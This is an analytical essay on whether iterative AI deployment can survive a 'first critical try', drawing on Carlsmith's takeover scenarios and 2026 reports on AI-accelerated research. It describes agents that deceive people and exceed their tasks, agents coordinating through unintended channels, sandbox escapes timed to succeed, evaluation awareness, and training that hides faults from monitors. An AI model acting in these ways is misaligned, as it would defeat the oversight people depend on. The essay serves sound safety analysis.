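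The cases also show only that a single attempt can fail. As one commenter points out, both sides in a war have one chance, and one of them often wins. To show that failure is likely, Yudkowsky needs the further claim that researchers understand the inside of an AI model far less well than NASA understood space. That claim is plausible, and it matters because engineers without a good theory can't tell which differences between a test and real conditions are dangerous.

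### Which attempts would be critical?

Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, defines the idea more precisely: an attempt is critical when AI agents first become able to kill or disempower all humans if they choose to. Carlsmith calls this ability a decisive strategic advantage and distinguishes four versions of it, depending on how many agents would have to act and whether they would need to cooperate.

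| Version | What would be enough for disaster | How people might prevent the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong relative to any one agent |
| Coordinated group | Several agents agree to try | Rely less on AI agents to restrain other agents, and stop agents from coordinating |
| Uncoordinated, short period | Many agents seek power at about the same time | Harder, because blocking communication is not enough |
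| Uncoordinated, long period | Many agents seek power separately over a longer time | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid the single-agent version and should try to. The coordinated version is more likely to arise if development continues, because people will probably need capable agents to defend computer networks and supervise other agents. Together, those agents may hold enough power to take over, even if none could alone.

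The coordinated version is the most defensible of the four because it does not require one system to get far ahead of the others. The July attack on Hugging Face also showed how readily agents can cooperate through a channel nobody intended them to have. Those agents were nowhere near able to take over the world, but developers can no longer assume that agents working on separate tasks will act independently. The single-agent version becomes more plausible if one system can improve itself very quickly.

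Agents might also act together without planning to. A war could give many of them an opportunity at once, or one agent's visible attempt could prompt others to join. If their attempts are months apart, people have time to learn from each, so this case is the easiest to reconcile with iterative deployment.

Carlsmith also separates the claim that an attempt is critical from the claim that it will probably fail. People landed on the moon at the first attempt because they had practised under similar enough conditions. The main question is whether working with weaker AI systems provides equally good practice. Developers also may not know when a critical attempt is under way, so they can't save their greatest caution for it.

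One success would not end the danger, because developers would go on to build more powerful systems. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay notes that the risk from each attempt has to fall quickly for the total to stay limited. If attempt k has an independent probability pₖ of causing an irreversible disaster, then

P(no disaster in n attempts) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Learning a little from each system is not enough to limit the cumulative risk if the series continues indefinitely. For example, if the first attempt carries a 10% risk and the kth carries 10%/k, the cumulative risk reaches 26% after ten attempts and 41% after a hundred, and it keeps rising towards certainty. If developers instead halve the risk each time, the cumulative risk never exceeds about 19%.

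### Would a dangerous system fail mildly first?

The assumption that failures start out mild is weakest for a system that can tell when it would be caught. An agent with an aim its developers would forbid has a reason to behave well while it is weak and closely watched, but loses that reason once it can achieve that aim. Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse, since such an agent could also recognise the tests meant to reveal its aim.

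Suppose an agent tries to escape its sandbox only when it expects to succeed, but any attempt would fail. If it misjudges its chances in one run in 100,000, ten million runs will produce about 100 failed attempts, which is plenty of warning. A later model with the same aim might make that mistake only once in a billion runs, so ten million runs would probably produce no attempts. Developers might credit their latest safety training, even though the model had only become better at judging its chances.

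Sam Marks, a researcher also quoted in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, replies that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it. Recent experience supports this. The agents in the July attack made little effort to disguise their reasoning, and staff had seen agents using a message board weeks earlier.

This is good evidence that today's agents often fail visibly, but weaker evidence that all of them do, since nobody can list the failures that went unnoticed. It is also unclear whether the visible failures are precursors of the failure Yudkowsky fears. Most involve agents that cheat or overreach to finish a task, and another commenter argues that such agents would not threaten human survival unless they also schemed for power. If so, the agents are less dangerous than they look, but their failures are poor practice for dealing with one that schemes. Even so, the July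 attack shows that an agent can do serious damage without any long-term aim.

### Small gains in ability can bring large gains in danger

Models' time horizons, the length of software task they can complete, have grown in fairly regular steps. The newsletter Understanding AI puts them at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Only two months before Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 had a time horizon about half as long.

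Whether a doubling in two months is a small step depends on what developers can learn in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this test can't show whether the latest steps were larger. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently beginning with the reasoning models of 2024. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is hard to check. Much of what a developer would need to know about a model's judgement is also hard to check.

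Steady improvement can suddenly change what an agent is able to do. Suppose an attack on a sandbox requires 20 steps in a row, and one mistake ends it. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. A developer who saw the first agent fail almost every time might conclude that the sandbox was strong, even though after two modest improvements the agent would usually defeat it.

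The calculation assumes that agents cannot retry, and safeguards could add steps or make each one harder. Developers can also measure success at individual steps, which gives earlier warning than waiting for a complete attack. Gradual progress therefore helps developers who measure these steps, but the resulting harm could still grow suddenly.

### Which corrections survive a new model?

Some corrections depend on the model more than others. A rule about who may stop a test, or a requirement to check that a sandbox has no internet access, applies to any agent. A repaired training task remains useful if developers train later models on it. But a sandbox that contained one agent may not contain one that is better at hacking, and training that makes one model honest may affect another differently.

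Two months after the July attack, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was again deceiving people and going beyond its tasks. Earlier corrections had not removed these faults, though the model may have received little of the newest training. The practice of testing models and refusing to release those that fail did carry over, and OpenAI cancelled the model. This practice protects the public only as long as the tests can detect the fault.

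A correction can also damage the means of making later ones, as the Viking update did. The nearest equivalent in AI is training a model against its own monitor. Suppose each round of such training has an 80% chance of removing the fault it targets and a 20% chance of only hiding it. If the outcomes are independent, five rounds aimed at five different faults have a 33% chance of removing all five.

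Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that later systems will help supervise their peers. Anthropic already needed Claude's help to search its old transcripts for break-ins, and without such help, supervision would become hopeless as agents did more work. But capable models tend to make similar mistakes, and none of the agents METR studied in the July attack warned a human. Those agents weren't assigned to watch the others, so a dedicated monitor might do better.

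Supervision by AI also makes a takeover by one agent less likely, but gives a group of agents more power if they cooperate. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to negotiate with one another and leave people out. Carlsmith suggests relying partly on AI systems that are not agents, on tools whose behaviour people can verify, and on preventing unmonitored communication. These measures seem less practical for a superintelligence, whose messages people might not understand, than for agents slightly more capable than people.

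### Learning time and the time between models

A correction that works is of little use if it comes when the system that needed it is already running. Developers noticed some recent failures within days, but Anthropic took about seven months to find its oldest known break-in. A full investigation can take weeks or months more.

New models can arrive faster than that. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November 2026, or one every 12 days on average. These versions offered different balances of speed and depth, so they were not four full steps in capability. The frequency of releases is therefore less informative than how much capability improves while developers are still working on a correction.

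For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying this pace, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

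At that rate, the seven months that passed before Anthropic found its oldest break-in would bring as much progress as about 13 months used to. To fall no further behind, the company would have to find and correct failures 1.9 times as fast.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and that including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Outside readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement for much of the conclusion.

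Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' labour would have to increase for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, so if only algorithms are improving faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. In a simple model, their rate of improvement is proportional to √(L × C), where L is researchers' labour and C is the computing power for experiments. If C is unchanged, L must be 4 to 9 times as large. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times because new ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about a 12-fold gain.

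AI could speed up safety work too, but only some of it. Suppose finding and correcting a failure takes 60 days: 40 for analysis and 20 for decisions, outside review and waiting to see whether the correction works. If AI makes only the analysis ten times faster, the total falls to 24 days. That is 2.5 times faster, enough to keep up with progress at 1.9 times the old rate. But if analysis originally takes only 30 of the 60 days, the total falls to 33 days, which is only 1.8 times faster, and the developer slowly falls behind. The speedup is therefore limited mainly by the steps that need people and calendar time, including the outside investigations that METR and GovAI want.

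People outside the companies may also be slow to learn how fast progress is. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A warning threshold gives people time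 to prepare only if the developer promptly announces that it has been crossed.

Google DeepMind gave a different account of its own progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* safety and security report (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Faisal recounts that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in late November that Gemini had improved in quality and been released faster in large part because AI systems were helping to improve their successors. Both statements could be true if AI sped up the later releases without yet changing the long-term pace of research. An outside assessment that used the same measure at both companies would show whether Anthropic is really moving faster. If Google's October finding still holds, Google does not yet need to learn faster to keep pace with its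 AI development.

Developers can also gain time by slowing down, as OpenAI did when it paused training after the July attack. Brinsa reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down in September. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) presents METR's finding alongside such calls. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to competitors, so a lasting slowdown would probably need an agreement. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests pausing at about the level of AGI, where mistakes would be serious enough to learn from but still survivable. Another objects that a ban or pause would also have to work the first time.

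### Observations that would favour each side

Developers and outside investigators could collect evidence on each premise before any system is able to cause irreversible harm.

| Question | Would favour iterative deployment | Would favour the first-critical-try argument |
|---|---|---|
| Do serious failures have mild precursors? | Searches of old records find earlier signs of nearly every serious failure | Serious failures keep appearing with no earlier sign |
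| Are the steps small enough? | Tests on one model predict the next one's dangerous abilities | New models repeatedly defeat safeguards that developers expected to hold |
| Do corrections carry over? | Old corrections work on new models without adjustment | The same faults return, or continue in forms that monitors miss |
| Does learning keep pace? | The time to a verified correction falls faster than the time between models | Developers release new models before they understand the last failure |

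Neither side can fully settle the question with evidence from weaker systems. A long run of successful corrections would not refute Yudkowsky, because his argument concerns systems whose failure nobody would survive, and for the same reason nobody could learn from the failure that proved him right. But if lessons stop holding when conditions change, some should also stop holding after smaller increases in capability. Both sides could therefore predict, before the next model is ready, which safeguards will still work on it. OpenAI, for example, could keep an unmodified copy of its current monitor, have investigators look for the next model's misconduct by other means, and measure how much of that misconduct the monitor misses.
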